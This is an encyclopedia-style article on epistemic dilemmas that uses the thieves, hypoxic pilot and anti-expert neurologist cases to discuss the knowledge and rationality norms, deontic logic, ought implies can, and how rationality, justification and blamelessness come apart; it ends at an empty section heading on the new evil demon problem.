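# Epistemic Dilemmas and Blame: Can a Rational Person Break an Epistemic Norm Without Fault?

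## Epistemic norms, dilemmas and blame

An epistemic dilemma is a situation in which every attitude open to a thinker violates some norm about what to believe. Philosophers have argued since Plato about the parallel question in ethics, whether a person can face a choice in which everything she might do is wrong. A stock example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between leaving home to fight fascism and staying with the mother who depended on him. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, took up the question about belief much later, and they disagree about whether epistemic dilemmas ever occur. If they do, a person in one breaks a norm whatever attitude she takes, and it is not obvious whether she is at fault, is excused, or needs no excuse.

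### Attitudes, norms and violations

Philosophers call the attitudes at issue doxastic attitudes. Given a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow, a person can believe it, disbelieve it (believe that it is false), suspend judgement about it, or have some degree of confidence in it. Suspending judgement is itself an attitude, unlike never having considered the matter.

An epistemic norm is a rule for belief based on truth, evidence or knowledge, not usefulness. *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Nick Hughes's survey of the debate, describes a boxer who has almost no chance against a much bigger opponent but would fight harder if she believed she was going to win. That belief would be useful, but it would break the norm of believing what the evidence supports. She can keep to the norm by expecting to lose, so her conflict is between the norm and what would help her in the fight, which is not an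 epistemic dilemma.

Hughes (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, builds his main case for dilemmas on two norms. The knowledge norm is to believe something only if you know it. Nobody can know what is false, so this norm forbids every false belief, however good the evidence for it, but it never requires belief. The rationality norm is to believe what it is rational for you to believe. It forbids belief without adequate evidence and, on the reading that produces dilemmas, also requires belief when the evidence is strong enough.

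A person violates a norm when she fails to do what it requires, whether or not she is at fault. If someone promises to be at a meeting and misses it because her train broke down, she has not kept her promise, but whether anyone should blame her is a separate question. Defenders of demanding norms such as the knowledge norm rely heavily on this distinction, and much of the argument about dilemmas concerns whether they are entitled to it.

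### Justification, excuse and exemption

Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, uses a scheme from P. F. Strawson to sort the ways a person accused of a violation can defend herself. A justification shows that she had sufficient reason for what she did, as when a driver crosses a solid white line to let an ambulance through. An excuse removes or reduces blame without making the act right. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist she could not have seen had no good reason to hit him, but she took proper care and showed no disregard for cyclists. An exemption puts someone outside the practice of blame, in general or on some matters, because she lacks the capacities needed to be answerable. Boult (2016), in *Excusing Prospective Agents*, describes a man whose perception is so unreliable after a severe stroke that he takes a cup of coffee for a bowl of soup. Nobody would blame him for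 the mistake or say that he had handled his evidence well.

An excuse differs from an exemption because, on Littlejohn's account, it presupposes that the person's rational capacities were in working order and that she used them well, so excusing her is partly a compliment. Being nudged does not excuse someone who could have seen the nudge coming and took no care to avoid it. Boult thinks this account leaves a gap for young children. A three-year-old who falls for a very convincing fake apple can still be criticized, since adults are training him to think, but he does not yet have the excellence that an excuse implies. Boult proposes a "proto-excuse" for him.

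### The thieves, the pilot and the anti-expert

Hughes's main example is based on a true story. A small-town church in northern Italy displays *The Crucifixion* by Pieter Brueghel the Younger. After weeks of planning, a gang of thieves disable the alarm, break in, take the picture from its frame and go home to celebrate, expecting a large ransom from the government. But the police, after a tip-off, had already put an identical-looking replica in the frame, set up a hidden camera and moved the real painting to a vault under the Uffizi.

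The knowledge norm forbids the thieves to believe that they have a Brueghel, because they do not have one. But everything they have seen suggests that the painting is genuine, so it would be irrational not to believe it. They therefore break the knowledge norm if they believe it and the rationality norm if they suspend judgement. Disbelief would be worse because it would break both norms. It would be irrational, and although it would be true, it would be a lucky guess rather than knowledge. Hughes points out that the same conflict arises from a weaker norm against believing what is false.

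The pilot's case involves higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you have reasoned or about what your evidence supports. In Hughes's version, Amelia has left Tangier for Casablanca in a plane without a pressurised cabin, and someone advises her over the radio to divert to Marrakesh. She reads the fuel gauge, does some arithmetic and concludes that she has enough fuel. Then ground control warns her that at 18,000 feet she is very likely to be suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that ruins this kind of reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. In fact she is not hypoxic, and her reasoning was flawless. One norm requires her to believe what her evidence about the fuel supports, which is that she can reach Marrakesh. Another requires her attitudes to fit her higher-order evidence, which means suspending judgement.

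A natural reply is that the warning changes her evidence, so that both norms now favour suspending judgement. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, gives a version of the case that makes this reply harder to defend. His pilot, Aisha, is rationally confident of two things: that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla was not, and that either Kayla was born in May or Layla and Lola both were. She infers that Karla was not born in May unless Layla was. The inference is valid, because if Karla was born in May then Kayla was not, and so Layla and Lola both were. Aisha then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, and her co-pilot, an expert logician in an oxygen mask, tells her that the conclusion does not follow. Evidence about the state of Aisha's brain cannot change whether it follows. If she drops the conclusion and keeps the premises, her beliefs conflict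 with logic; if she keeps the conclusion, she disregards powerful evidence that she cannot be trusted on the point. Christensen thinks that ordinary evidence works in the same way. When a detective learns that a drug has probably impaired his reasoning about a case, a colleague who read the whole file, including the report about the drug, could still easily see who did it.

The third case comes from the philosopher Earl Conee, and Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* quotes a later telling of it. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe that their brains are in a certain state, S, if and only if their brains are not in that state. She has watched many trials and has every reason to think the device reliable. The device is then placed on her own head and switched on. She knows that her brain is in state S if and only if she does not believe that it is. Philosophers call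 such a person an anti-expert about the proposition that her brain is in state S.

If she believes the proposition, it is false, and she can work that out. If she disbelieves it, she does not believe it, so it is true and her disbelief is mistaken. If she suspends judgement, she does not believe it either, so it is still true. She can work this out just by noticing that she is suspending judgement and taking one elementary step of logic. But once she concludes that the proposition is true, she believes it, and it is false again.

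The norm of following one's evidence is enough on its own to create the dilemma, since it forbids her both to believe the proposition and not to believe it. The dilemma can also arise without a machine. For example, a runner may have excellent evidence that she will win a race and also know that believing it would make her overconfident and cause her to lose.

Conee thought that the anti-expert should suspend judgement and not draw the last inference, even though she knows both its premises. Roy Sorensen called this a "low account of rationality" and argued that she should refuse to accept that she is an anti-expert, however strong the evidence. Raleigh replies with the thought "I am not in this total current mental state", where "this" state includes the thought itself. He argues that a thinker can deduce, just by considering that thought, that a condition much like the neurologist's applies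 to her. If he is right, she has no laboratory evidence to discount, so Sorensen's advice does not help.

The three conflicts differ in how much of the conflict the person in it can recognize. The thieves can't recognize theirs at all, because if they learned that the painting was a replica, it would no longer be rational for them to think it genuine, and the conflict would disappear. Hughes says something similar about Amelia. If she knew that her evidence about the fuel still called for belief, the warning would no longer give her grounds for doubt. But she can suspect that she is in a conflict. Ground control has told her only that she is probably hypoxic, so she can consider that her calculations may have been right and that she may be ignoring good evidence by suspending judgement. Christensen imagines that Aisha might even see how her conclusion follows and still be unable to trust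 what she sees. The neurologist has no such uncertainty, because she can examine each option before choosing one and find something wrong with it.

How visible a dilemma is to the person in it does not depend strictly on which norms conflict. Hughes also describes an author who writes a book of a million of her beliefs and hears from fact-checkers that exactly one is wrong, but not which one. She knows that the knowledge norm and the rationality norm conflict somewhere in her book, but not where. Visibility matters because ignorance is one of the most common excuses. The thieves can plead ignorance fully, the pilot only in part, and the neurologist not at all.

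### Dilemmic, "dilemmish" and non-dilemmic views

A dilemmist holds that such dilemmas are real. But writers use the word "dilemma" so differently that they may disagree about whether a theory is dilemmist. Hughes therefore arranges the theories along a spectrum.

The views at one end, which he calls dilemmic, hold that the situation is as it appears: the norms are genuine, they rule out every option, and no option is better than the rest. Hughes defends such a view about the thieves and counts Timothy Williamson as an ally. Thomas Brouwer and Graham Priest defend one about anti-experts.

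Non-dilemmic views, at the other end, hold that there is no real conflict. Most epistemologists say this about the thieves, because they do not think the knowledge norm is a genuine norm. They disagree about the pilot. Dogmatists, as Hughes calls them, think that Amelia should keep believing, since her evidence about the fuel is as good as it ever was. Awkwardly, she could then take her own good reasoning as a sign that she is immune to hypoxia. Defeatists, including Richard Feldman, think that she should suspend judgement and that nothing is wrong with her if she does. But their rule also makes it rational to commit a fallacy, given strong enough evidence that the fallacy is good reasoning. Nick Leonard holds that, both here and for anti-experts, it is indeterminate what the thinker should believe.

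The views in between, which Hughes calls "dilemmish", admit a conflict and try to soften it. Christensen holds a priority view, on which the norms really conflict in the pilot's case but suspending judgement is less irrational than carrying on. Littlejohn has suggested that the knowledge norm and the rationality norm involve different senses of "ought", so that there is no single sense in which the thieves both ought and ought not to believe. Others treat one norm as a standard for judging beliefs good or bad, and only the other as a rule about what to do. Christensen counts a case as a dilemma if every attitude violates some norm, even when one attitude is less bad than the rest. Mona Simion, who does not use the word this way, argues in *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* (2024) for a modest scepticism about whether epistemic dilemmas occur.

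Much of the resistance to the thieves' dilemma comes from ideas about blame. The thieves cannot tell that they lack knowledge, and they would be irrational to withhold belief. Objectors argue that we would think well of someone who believed as they do, that a person who deserves praise has done nothing wrong, and that the knowledge norm can therefore be at most an ideal. Hughes answers that anyone who accepts the pilot's dilemma has already given up this reasoning. The pilot is also subject to a requirement that she cannot recognise and would be irrational to meet, and we would think well of her for suspending judgement.

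Christensen accepts the pilot's dilemma but sets aside dilemmas like the thieves'. He argues that a false belief based on excellent evidence does not reflect badly on the believer, just as it does not reflect badly on a nurse that somebody has undetectably swapped the medicine in his bottle for poison. Illogical beliefs, by contrast, generally do point to an imperfection in the thinker. But he also grants that we may hold the pilot blameless for her illogical beliefs, so he cannot use blame to separate the two kinds of dilemma. He has to rely instead on the difference between the standards of a well-functioning mind and standards that depend on how the world happens to be. That difference is real, but it does not show that only standards of the first kind are norms.

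If epistemic norms only ever forbid beliefs and never require them, both the thieves and the pilot could also comply by having no attitude to the question, not even suspended judgement. The argument that norms never require beliefs is that evidence supports too many of them. A glance at a tree supports the belief that it has more than ten leaves, more than a hundred, at least two branches, and so on without end, and nobody has a duty to believe all of that. Hughes considers one reply, that the duty covers only questions that interest the thinker. The thieves are interested in whether they have a Brueghel because they are waiting for a ransom, and the pilot is interested in her fuel because she is working out whether she can reach Marrakesh.

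Hughes sees two pictures of epistemic norms behind the disputes about cases. On the first, a thinker can always find out what the norms require, use them as guidance and comply with them, and violating a norm is closely tied to deserving blame, so dilemmas are impossible from the outset. On the second, none of these links is guaranteed, and dilemmas may well arise.

The dispute continues. The collection *Epistemic Dilemmas* (2021) included both Conee's "Epistemic Dilemmas Denied" and Christensen's defence of such dilemmas, and two more collections followed in 2026. Schmidt and Grajner's *Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Normativity* (Routledge, 2026) contains twelve new papers, and Hughes's *Essays on Epistemic Dilemmas* (Oxford University Press, 2026) contains seventeen essays.

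Suppose the dilemmists are right about at least one of the three cases. Many philosophers would reject this supposition because they hold that ought implies can. If nobody is required to do what she cannot do, then nobody can be bound to break a requirement. But if that principle does not hold for belief, the thinker has violated a norm and could not have avoided it. She might still be fully rational, or she might need an excuse. It is also unclear what blaming her for a belief would consist in, or whether she should be left with anything like guilt. She still has to think something about the painting, the fuel or the state of her brain, so she needs to know which norm to break.

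## When breaking a norm cannot be avoided

A thinker may be unable to comply with an epistemic norm because of logic, because of her own limits, or because she cannot find out what the norm requires of her. Logic is the obstacle when nobody could comply with two norms at once, however skilled or well informed. For example, one norm might require the pilot to believe that she has enough fuel while another requires her not to believe it. Personal limits are the obstacle when someone cleverer or healthier could comply. A compulsion may hold a belief in place, a young child may lack a concept he needs to make sense of what he sees, and nobody can believe everything that follows from what she knows.

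Hidden facts are a different kind of obstacle. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, describes a nurse who must give morphine to any patient in severe pain. She has the morphine, but one patient is in such a bad way that he shows no outward sign of his pain. She could inject him, but if she did, she would comply with the rule only by coincidence.

The thieves face two of these obstacles at once. They can comply with the knowledge norm, since they could stop believing that they have a Brueghel, but they have no way of knowing that the norm applies to them. Logic becomes an obstacle only when the rationality norm also requires the belief. A philosopher who accepts the knowledge norm but rejects the rationality norm therefore avoids the dilemma, but she still has to say that the thieves are breaking a rule and cannot find out that they are.

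In a sense, people can also hardly ever choose what to believe. Nobody could earn £100 by deciding to believe that the world is flat. If this lack of control cancelled requirements, there would be few or no epistemic norms, and so no epistemic dilemmas. Hughes therefore sets the problem aside. His opponents accept that there are norms for belief and deny only that these norms could be impossible to satisfy together.

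### From a dilemma to a contradiction

The claim that a thief ought to believe that the painting is genuine does not contradict the claim that he ought not to believe it. Dilemmists would contradict the first claim if they said that it is *not the case* that he ought to believe it, but they do not say that. Deriving a contradiction requires further principles from standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation and permission. One is agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. Another is that ought implies can. With O for "he ought to" and B for "believe that the painting is genuine", the argument runs as follows.

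1. O(B), by the rationality norm.
2. O(not-B), by the knowledge norm.
3. O(B and not-B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
4. He cannot both believe and not believe that the painting is genuine.
5. It is not the case that O(B and not-B), from 4 by ought implies can.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so a dilemmist has to give up either agglomeration or "ought implies can". Bernard Williams gave up agglomeration in 1965 to allow for moral dilemmas, and Bas van Fraassen and Ruth Barcan Marcus later did the same. Hughes extends their solution to belief. The thief can believe that the painting is genuine, and he can not believe it, but he cannot do both, and without agglomeration no norm requires him to. Hughes can therefore keep "ought implies can" in its usual form.

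He illustrates how agglomeration fails with a pair of promises. You promise Jack that tomorrow you will meet him and not Jill, and you promise Jill that you will meet her and not Jack. Plausibly, both promises bind you. A single duty to meet both of them and neither of them is much harder to make sense of, since there is no possible situation in which you fulfil it.

Hughes also suggests that a familiar puzzle about belief counts against agglomeration, though it is weaker evidence than the promises. It is rational for a person to think that at least one of her many rational beliefs is false, and presumably rationality does not also require her to believe that they are all true. He argues that agglomeration would impose that requirement. But agglomeration only requires her to hold all of the beliefs together, which she already does. Requiring her to believe the one long statement that they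 are all true takes a further principle about combining beliefs, and she could reject that principle instead of agglomeration.

Agglomeration causes dilemmists another problem, which logicians call deontic explosion. In standard deontic logic, if you ought to do one thing and doing it entails doing another, you ought to do the other too. Since a contradiction entails everything, step 3 would imply that the thief ought to do anything at all, including burning down the church. Lou Goble blocks this result by restricting the entailment rule to acts that are permitted. His restriction lets a dilemmist keep agglomeration, but steps 3 and 5 still clash, so she would have to give up ought implies can.

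Dropping agglomeration also removes the justification for some ordinary inferences. Someone who ought to lock the door and ought to turn off the gas surely ought to do both, so a dilemmist needs some weaker rule that preserves inferences like this one. Hughes admits that deontic logic will probably become more complicated, but he thinks this is worth accepting because it keeps both epistemic norms and because the standard system already has many paradoxes. Goble and John Horty have developed logics that permit dilemmas.

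Standard deontic logic also rules out dilemmas more directly, through two principles. The first is that whatever you ought to do, you may do. The second is that you may do something exactly when it is not the case that you ought not to do it. Together they imply that if you ought to do something, it is not the case that you ought not to do it. As van Fraassen pointed out, that is just the claim that there are no dilemmas, so it cannot serve as an independent argument against them.

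A stronger version of "ought implies can" raises a more serious difficulty. This aggregated principle holds that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, then you can do both. It does not depend on agglomeration, so the argument about the thief is shorter.

1. O(B).
2. O(not-B).
3. If 1 and 2 are both true, he can both believe and not believe that the painting is genuine, by the aggregated principle.
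4. He cannot do that, so 1 and 2 are not both true.

A dilemmist can escape only by rejecting the principle, and she must reject it for every sense of "can", because anything a person can do in a stronger sense is at least logically possible. Hughes argues that she can still keep "ought implies can", because the best arguments for it do not support its aggregated relative. This is meant to answer the worry that keeping one and rejecting the other is arbitrary, since a pair of demands that nobody can jointly meet looks as pointless as a single demand that nobody can meet.

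### Arguments from ability

The argument Hughes finds most powerful comes from Peter Graham, who does not accept it himself. You have no moral duty to end all suffering by snapping your fingers, but you would have that duty if you were able to do it. The obvious explanation is that people have duties only to do what they can do.

Hughes gives an epistemic counterpart. Rationality does not require anyone to believe all the logical consequences of what she knows. But if her mind were so powerful that each consequence was as obvious to her as 1 + 1 = 2, rationality would seem to require her to believe them all. Ability again appears to make the difference. The claim about the powerful mind is the weak point. If duties to believe extend only to questions that interest the thinker, as some dilemmists may want to say, even she would have no duty to believe consequences that did not interest her.

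The argument for the aggregated principle requires a case in which a person can do each of several things but not all of them, has no duty to do each, and would have a duty to do each if she could do them all. Hughes gives a moral example. A medic has 100 dying patients and a single dose of a drug that could cure any one of them. It seems that she must cure somebody but has no duty to each patient to cure him. If she had 100 doses, she would have that duty to every patient.

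Hughes replies that we find the case persuasive because the number of patients is so large. With two patients and one dose, he finds it much less clear that the medic has no duty to each, and believers in moral dilemmas start from cases of this kind. He adds that epistemic norms never require anyone to take a hundred incompatible attitudes to one proposition. That is true, but an epistemic parallel to the medic's case can involve many propositions. Someone who glances at a tree could form any one of the countless beliefs that her evidence supports, but not all of them. A natural explanation of why she has no duty to form each is that she could not form them all. This explanation relies on the aggregated principle, so dilemmists need a different one. The most promising is again that most of those beliefs are of no interest to her.

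Another argument for both principles is that norms should guide people, and telling someone both to believe something and not to believe it gives them no guidance. Hughes answers that guidance depends on knowing what a norm requires as well as being able to do it. The nurse is able to do what the norm requires, but it does not guide her because she does not know that her patient is in pain. Timothy Williamson has argued that any nontrivial condition sometimes holds when we cannot tell that it does. For example, someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up very gradually will at some point still feel cold without being in a position to know it. If Williamson is right, every norm sometimes fails to guide people, and limiting norms to what people can do would not prevent that.

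Hughes also argues that a useful norm does not have to guide every time. In an example he borrows from Amia Srinivasan, setting one more place at the Passover table than there will be guests is a good rule, even though guests sometimes fail to turn up. When the evidence is not misleading, the same belief satisfies the norms of truth and rationality, and both are easy to follow. When it is misleading, the norm against false belief fails to guide even without the rationality norm. Hughes concedes that a theory containing only the rationality norm may guide more often than his, but "believe whatever you feel like believing" would guide more often still, and nobody thinks that is a good norm.

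This defence works better for the thieves than for the neurologist, who lacks guidance because of the conflict, not because of hidden facts. A dilemmist can still say that the norm guides most people most of the time, but not that the neurologist would have lacked guidance just as much without the conflict.

Bart Streumer argues that ought implies can because a requirement to do something gives you a reason to do it, and nobody has a reason to do what they cannot do. Hughes replies that even if this is right, it does not support the aggregated principle, because reasons do not always combine. Fingerprints may give a detective a reason to believe John stole the diamonds, and an eyewitness may give her a reason to believe Jack did. But if she knows the thief acted alone, she has no reason to believe both did it.

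David Copp argues that it would be unfair for morality to require the impossible. Hughes thinks it would be just as unfair to require something of a person who could not know about the requirement, so anyone who accepts Copp's argument would have to reject such requirements too. Hughes finds it more plausible that it would be unfair to *blame* someone for what she could not avoid.

There is also an argument from blame that you are required to do only what you can do. If you are required to do something, you are blameworthy for not doing it, and you are blameworthy only if you could have done it. Hughes rejects the first premise, since a person with a good enough excuse can be blameless for failing to do what is required. But he does not think that inability always excuses. Someone who should know better may read a partisan website so often that he can no longer believe a certain politician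 is prone to lying, and he can be to blame for getting into that state.

### Evidence against ought implies can

Hughes also gives a counterexample to "ought implies can", in which a man is so paranoid that he cannot help interpreting every sign as evidence that a shadowy organisation is out to get him. It is hard to accept that he is doing nothing wrong epistemically just because he cannot do better.

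Whether the paranoid man cannot do better depends on what counts as an ability. *The Ethics of Delusional Belief* treats a person as able to believe otherwise if she could have done something in searching for, gathering or processing evidence that would have led her to give up the belief. By this test, a defence minister who sits on the beach instead of reading a report on fraud in his army may well have been able to believe otherwise, because he could have read it. The same may be true of many people with paranoid beliefs, if talking to a friend or going over the evidence slowly would have changed their minds. The paranoid man is a real counterexample only if nothing he could have done with his evidence would have changed his.

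A defender of "ought implies can" may say that the man's belief is bad in the way a faulty thermometer's reading is bad, without conceding that he has violated a requirement. Hughes's example does not rule this out, and we would say something similar about someone who is exempt from blame because of a stroke. But the defender would need to explain why the man's reasoning is merely a malfunction when the same reasoning in a healthier person would be a violation.

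If the counterexample succeeds, it shows that norms can require what a particular person is psychologically unable to do. It does not establish that there are dilemmas, which involve demands that are logically impossible to meet together. A philosopher could accept the first kind of requirement and reject the second. The case of the paranoid man does, however, weaken the argument about logical consequences, because that argument depends on limits to people's intellectual abilities.

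Experimental philosophers have tested whether ordinary people accept that ought implies can. Buckwalter and Turri (2015) began with moral duties in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, which reports eight experiments. In the first, Walter has promised to pick up Brown at the airport, but a car accident or, in another version, clinical depression makes him unable to. Participants chose one of four statements about Walter's obligation and ability, two of which denied that he was obligated (Henne, Chituc and colleagues 2016). Participants repeatedly judged that people like Walter had obligations they were unable to fulfil, regardless of the kind of inability, how long it lasted or how serious the consequences were. Their judgements of blame, however, did depend on ability.

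Judgements about a non-moral obligation differed, so the earlier results could not be assumed to hold for belief. Buckwalter and Turri (2018), in *Inability and Obligation in Intellectual Evaluation*, therefore ran four further experiments about what people ought to believe. Participants sometimes judged that a person had a responsibility to believe something that the person was unable to believe. They also sometimes held people responsible for failing to form true beliefs on good evidence, whether or not the failure had serious consequences. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ability is not part of the ordinary concept of a responsibility to believe.

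Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that problems in the design of the moral experiments produced their results. With a revised design, they found that people do treat obligation as depending on ability. Also, someone who says that Walter is "obligated" to go to the airport may mean only that he made a promise and has not been released from it. A duty to believe does not rest on a promise, so this second worry does not apply directly to the later experiments.

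Such experiments can show whether a principle is part of a word's ordinary meaning. If "she ought to, but she can't" were a contradiction in terms, competent speakers should not keep asserting it. But the experiments cannot show whether people are right about what anyone ought to believe. They also concern responsibilities that a person cannot meet, rather than two norms that require opposite things, so they provide little evidence about the aggregated principle.

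Hughes uses experiments differently, to suggest that the aggregated principle seems so plausible because people find it hard to separate violation from blame. Turri and Blouw found that when someone broke a rule blamelessly, people tended to judge that she had not broken it at all. Chituc and colleagues found that people were more willing to say that someone ought to do the impossible when the inability was her own fault. But Buckwalter and Turri's participants did separate violation from blame in the moral experiments, since they still attributed the obligation but not the blame. A dilemmist can cite those results to show that common sense supports her, or cite Hughes's explanation to show why common sense misleads people, but using either weakens the other.

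### Conflicts with a winner

Simion accepts that epistemic norms often conflict but doubts that these conflicts are dilemmas. On her definition, a dilemma requires that every option violate a norm and that no norm take precedence. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a drowning child, two norms conflict, but there is no dilemma because saving the child matters more.

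One norm can also take precedence over another without being weightier. Suppose someone tells you that the train leaves at eight, and you then learn that he is a compulsive liar. The discovery undercuts his testimony, which no longer gives you a reason to believe anything, but it isn't a reason to think that the train leaves at some other time. In other cases, one norm derives from another. Simion describes George, a habitual promise-breaker who has promised to call Anna at exactly noon. His watch is an hour fast. When it says 11.45, he decides to take a nap and call late, but he ends up calling at exactly noon. He has kept his promise, though a conscientious person would have called when the watch said twelve. The norm of acting as a promise-keeper would act derives from the norm of keeping promises, so Simion gives priority to the norm of keeping promises.

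She applies this to a case much like the pilot's. A logic student is certain of a logical truth until her professor tells her that she has taken a drug that leaves people with only a 50 per cent chance of getting such problems right. In fact it was a placebo. Simion thinks the warning partly undercuts the student's evidence, leaving equal support for the statement and its negation, so the student should suspend judgement and violates no norm by doing so. Christensen would reply that a warning about a drug cannot change what follows from what. Simion denies that evidence can support a belief while also supporting the view that it does not support that belief. This is their main disagreement, and the distinction between conflicts and dilemmas does not settle it.

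Simion adds that thinkers can usually escape a dilemma in a way that people facing moral dilemmas cannot. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi doctor orders a mother in Auschwitz to choose which of her two children will die, and if she refuses he will kill both. A thinker with equally good evidence on both sides can suspend judgement instead of choosing. But this helps only when one norm favours belief and the other favours disbelief. In the case of the thieves, one norm favours belief and the other *non*-belief, and suspending judgement would break the rationality norm.

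Simion tries to construct a case in which suspending judgement is also ruled out. Three equally reliable witnesses give testimony. Mary says that the train leaves at eight, John says that it does not, and Anna says that it would be epistemically wrong to suspend judgement about it. Simion is not sure that this is a true dilemma, because it may be right to suspend judgement about everything, including what the evidence supports.

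Hughes regards the dispute over the word "dilemma" as verbal. For the thinker, it matters whether the losing norm still applies. If a discovery fully undercuts her reason to believe something, she violates no norm by not believing it. If one norm merely outweighs another, the weaker norm may still apply, and breaking it may still need a justification. Simion says George would deserve blame whichever of his two norms he broke, although she does not think he faces a dilemma. Her verdict rests partly on George's bad character, but it still implies that ranking the norms is not enough to determine who is to blame.

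### Having no attitude

Mark Nelson argues that evidence supports too many beliefs for there to be duties to believe. This would let someone escape a dilemma by having no attitude at all, but suspending judgement is not always a substitute. Suppose the murder weapon belonged to the defendant, the body was in his basement, cameras filmed the killing and nobody could have framed him. Hughes points out that someone who considers whether the defendant did it and suspends judgement is making a mistake. Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan nevertheless hold that one kind of suspension is always acceptable. Their view would help the thieves only if this kind of suspension satisfied the rationality norm even when the evidence is overwhelming, and dilemmists deny that any form of non-belief could do that.

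Besides limiting duties to questions that interest the thinker, Hughes suggests two replies to Nelson. The first is that rationality requires belief only in what is especially obvious, as the painting's authenticity appears to be to the thieves, though he worries that there may still be too many obvious truths to believe. The second is that the duty concerns dispositional belief, which a person can have without thinking about it. Most people have never considered whether Angela Merkel's father was more than five metres tall, but in this sense they already believe that he was not. Holding countless such beliefs takes no effort. On this reply, having no attitude is also harder than it sounds, since a thief who puts the painting out of his mind but still expects the ransom has a dispositional belief that it is a Brueghel.

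Simion limits the duty differently. She holds that people ought to believe what they are in a position to know, and that their cognitive capacities limit how much that is. A person therefore has no duty to believe everything happening in front of her eyes. Buckley, in *Against Evidential Minimalism*, comes closer to Nelson's view, arguing that someone can have strong evidence for a claim without thereby having a reason to believe it.

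A duty to believe might also depend on attention. *Epistemic Oughts of Attention* contrasts two views. The first is that people ought to believe whatever they have sufficient and undefeated evidence for. The second, a weaker view from Cohen, is that they have no such duty about questions they are not attending to. Even the weaker view may be enough for the dilemmist's argument, since the thieves are thinking about the painting and the pilot is thinking about her fuel.

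Nelson's argument also applies to the neurologist. Hughes describes her as someone whose every option is forbidden rather than someone with a duty to believe, but forbidding her from not believing that her brain is in state S amounts to requiring her to believe it. If there are no duties to believe, she too is free to have no attitude. On the weaker view about attention, she has this freedom only while she is not considering the question.

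## Being rational, being justified and being blameless

The thieves who think they have a Brueghel seem both rational and blameless, but these are different verdicts. People can be blameless for beliefs they formed badly, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be to blame for a belief she formed well. A third term, "justified", is harder to define. In 1985 William Alston complained that epistemologists used it without examining what they meant, which hid important differences between several concepts. *The Composite Nature of Epistemic Justification* lists three popular accounts: a justified belief is one that is permissible to hold, one that is epistemically good, or one that the thinker holds blamelessly.

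Many epistemologists use "justified" to mean roughly "rational". Others reserve it for beliefs that meet the norm for believing, whatever that norm is. Jonathan Sutton, for example, holds that a belief is justified if and only if it is knowledge. His use is closer to Strawson's scheme, which separates justifications from excuses. On that use, the thieves' belief is unjustified, though it is rational and blameless.

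### Finding a case for each combination

In *The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification* (1988), Alston argued that being justified cannot be the same as being blameless. He imagined a man who grew up in an isolated community where everyone treats the tribe's traditions as authoritative, and who has never met anyone who questions them. Nobody could reasonably blame him for believing what he learned from the traditions, but they may be very poor grounds for thinking it true.

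Other people's word is often good evidence, so if every adult he trusts agrees about where the river rises, it may be rational for him to believe them. The example is more convincing if he was taught a bad method. Suppose the elders taught him to predict harvests from tea leaves and to forget the predictions that failed. His predictions are then irrational, but he has had no chance to learn better.

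Lecture notes from UC Davis explain that Alston also distinguished two kinds of obligation. You fulfil an objective obligation only if you bring about what it requires, but you can fulfil a subjective one by doing what you believe will probably bring it about, which is usually enough to make you blameless. The villager is blameless because he has done his best by his own standards, but those standards are poor. Booth (2005), in *Epistemic Justification as a Normative Concept*, defends the view, which Alston attacked, that justification depends on obligations that it is blameworthy to neglect. Nottelmann (2013) argues that explaining justification through blameless belief works better than explaining it through permissible belief, but still does not save that view.

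According to Lasonen-Aarnio's *The Prescriptive and the Hypological*, a belief can also be knowledge without being rational. Amelia, the pilot, worked out correctly that she had enough fuel. If she ignores the warning about hypoxia and sticks to her conclusion, she may still know that it is true, but she is being obstinate, and obstinate pilots are often wrong. She is open to blame for believing something she knows if she ignores the warning out of pride, but not if a brain disorder prevents her from taking it in. Many epistemologists would say the warning destroys her knowledge, so these two combinations are more controversial than the villager's.

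Rational beliefs that are blameworthy are harder to find. The most promising cases involve negligent inquiry. In *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Ballarini mentions Brian Weatherson's example of a man who sees a carton of orange juice in the fridge and fails to realise that the house needs more. He knows that his flatmate tends to put empty cartons back, but he doesn't check. Weatherson finds him epistemically blameworthy. Sanford Goldberg says of similar cases that the person should have known better and that his belief is therefore unjustified. But the man's belief does not seem rational, because given what he knows about his flatmate, seeing a carton is weak evidence that there is any juice.

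The defence minister who sits on the beach instead of reading a report on fraud has the same problem, since he knows there is a report he has not read. Suppose instead that he told his staff years ago never to bring him bad news and has since forgotten doing so. Everything he now hears suggests that the army is honest, and he believes it is. His belief fits his evidence, but that evidence is one-sided because of the order he gave.

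The minister is clearly to blame for giving the instruction. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that a person is epistemically to blame for a belief only if it comes from poor ways of forming or keeping beliefs. On her account, his belief is blameless if he now reasons as well as anyone could. Others may think that blame for negligence extends to its predictable results, as it does when a drunk driver causes a crash, and so blame him for the belief too. He is therefore blameworthy and his belief is rational, but it is debatable whether he is to blame for the belief.

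The table below uses "justified" in Sutton's sense, so that only knowledge counts.

| Belief | Rational | Justified | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks at her desk in good light and believes that there is a cup on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thieves believe that they have a Brueghel | Yes | No | Yes |
| The villager predicts a good harvest from tea leaves | No | No | Yes |
| A man dismisses overwhelming evidence and believes that the Earth is flat | No | No | No |
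| Amelia keeps her correct conclusion out of pride | No | Yes, if she still knows | No |
| Amelia keeps it because of a brain disorder | No | Yes, if she still knows | Yes |
| The minister believes that his corrupt army is honest | Yes, on the evidence he has | No | Disputed |

The missing combination is a belief that is rational, justified and blameworthy. Someone who learns a secret by reading her sister's diary comes close to having such a belief, but her wrong was reading the diary, which is a moral wrong rather than an epistemic one.

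### The new evil demon problem

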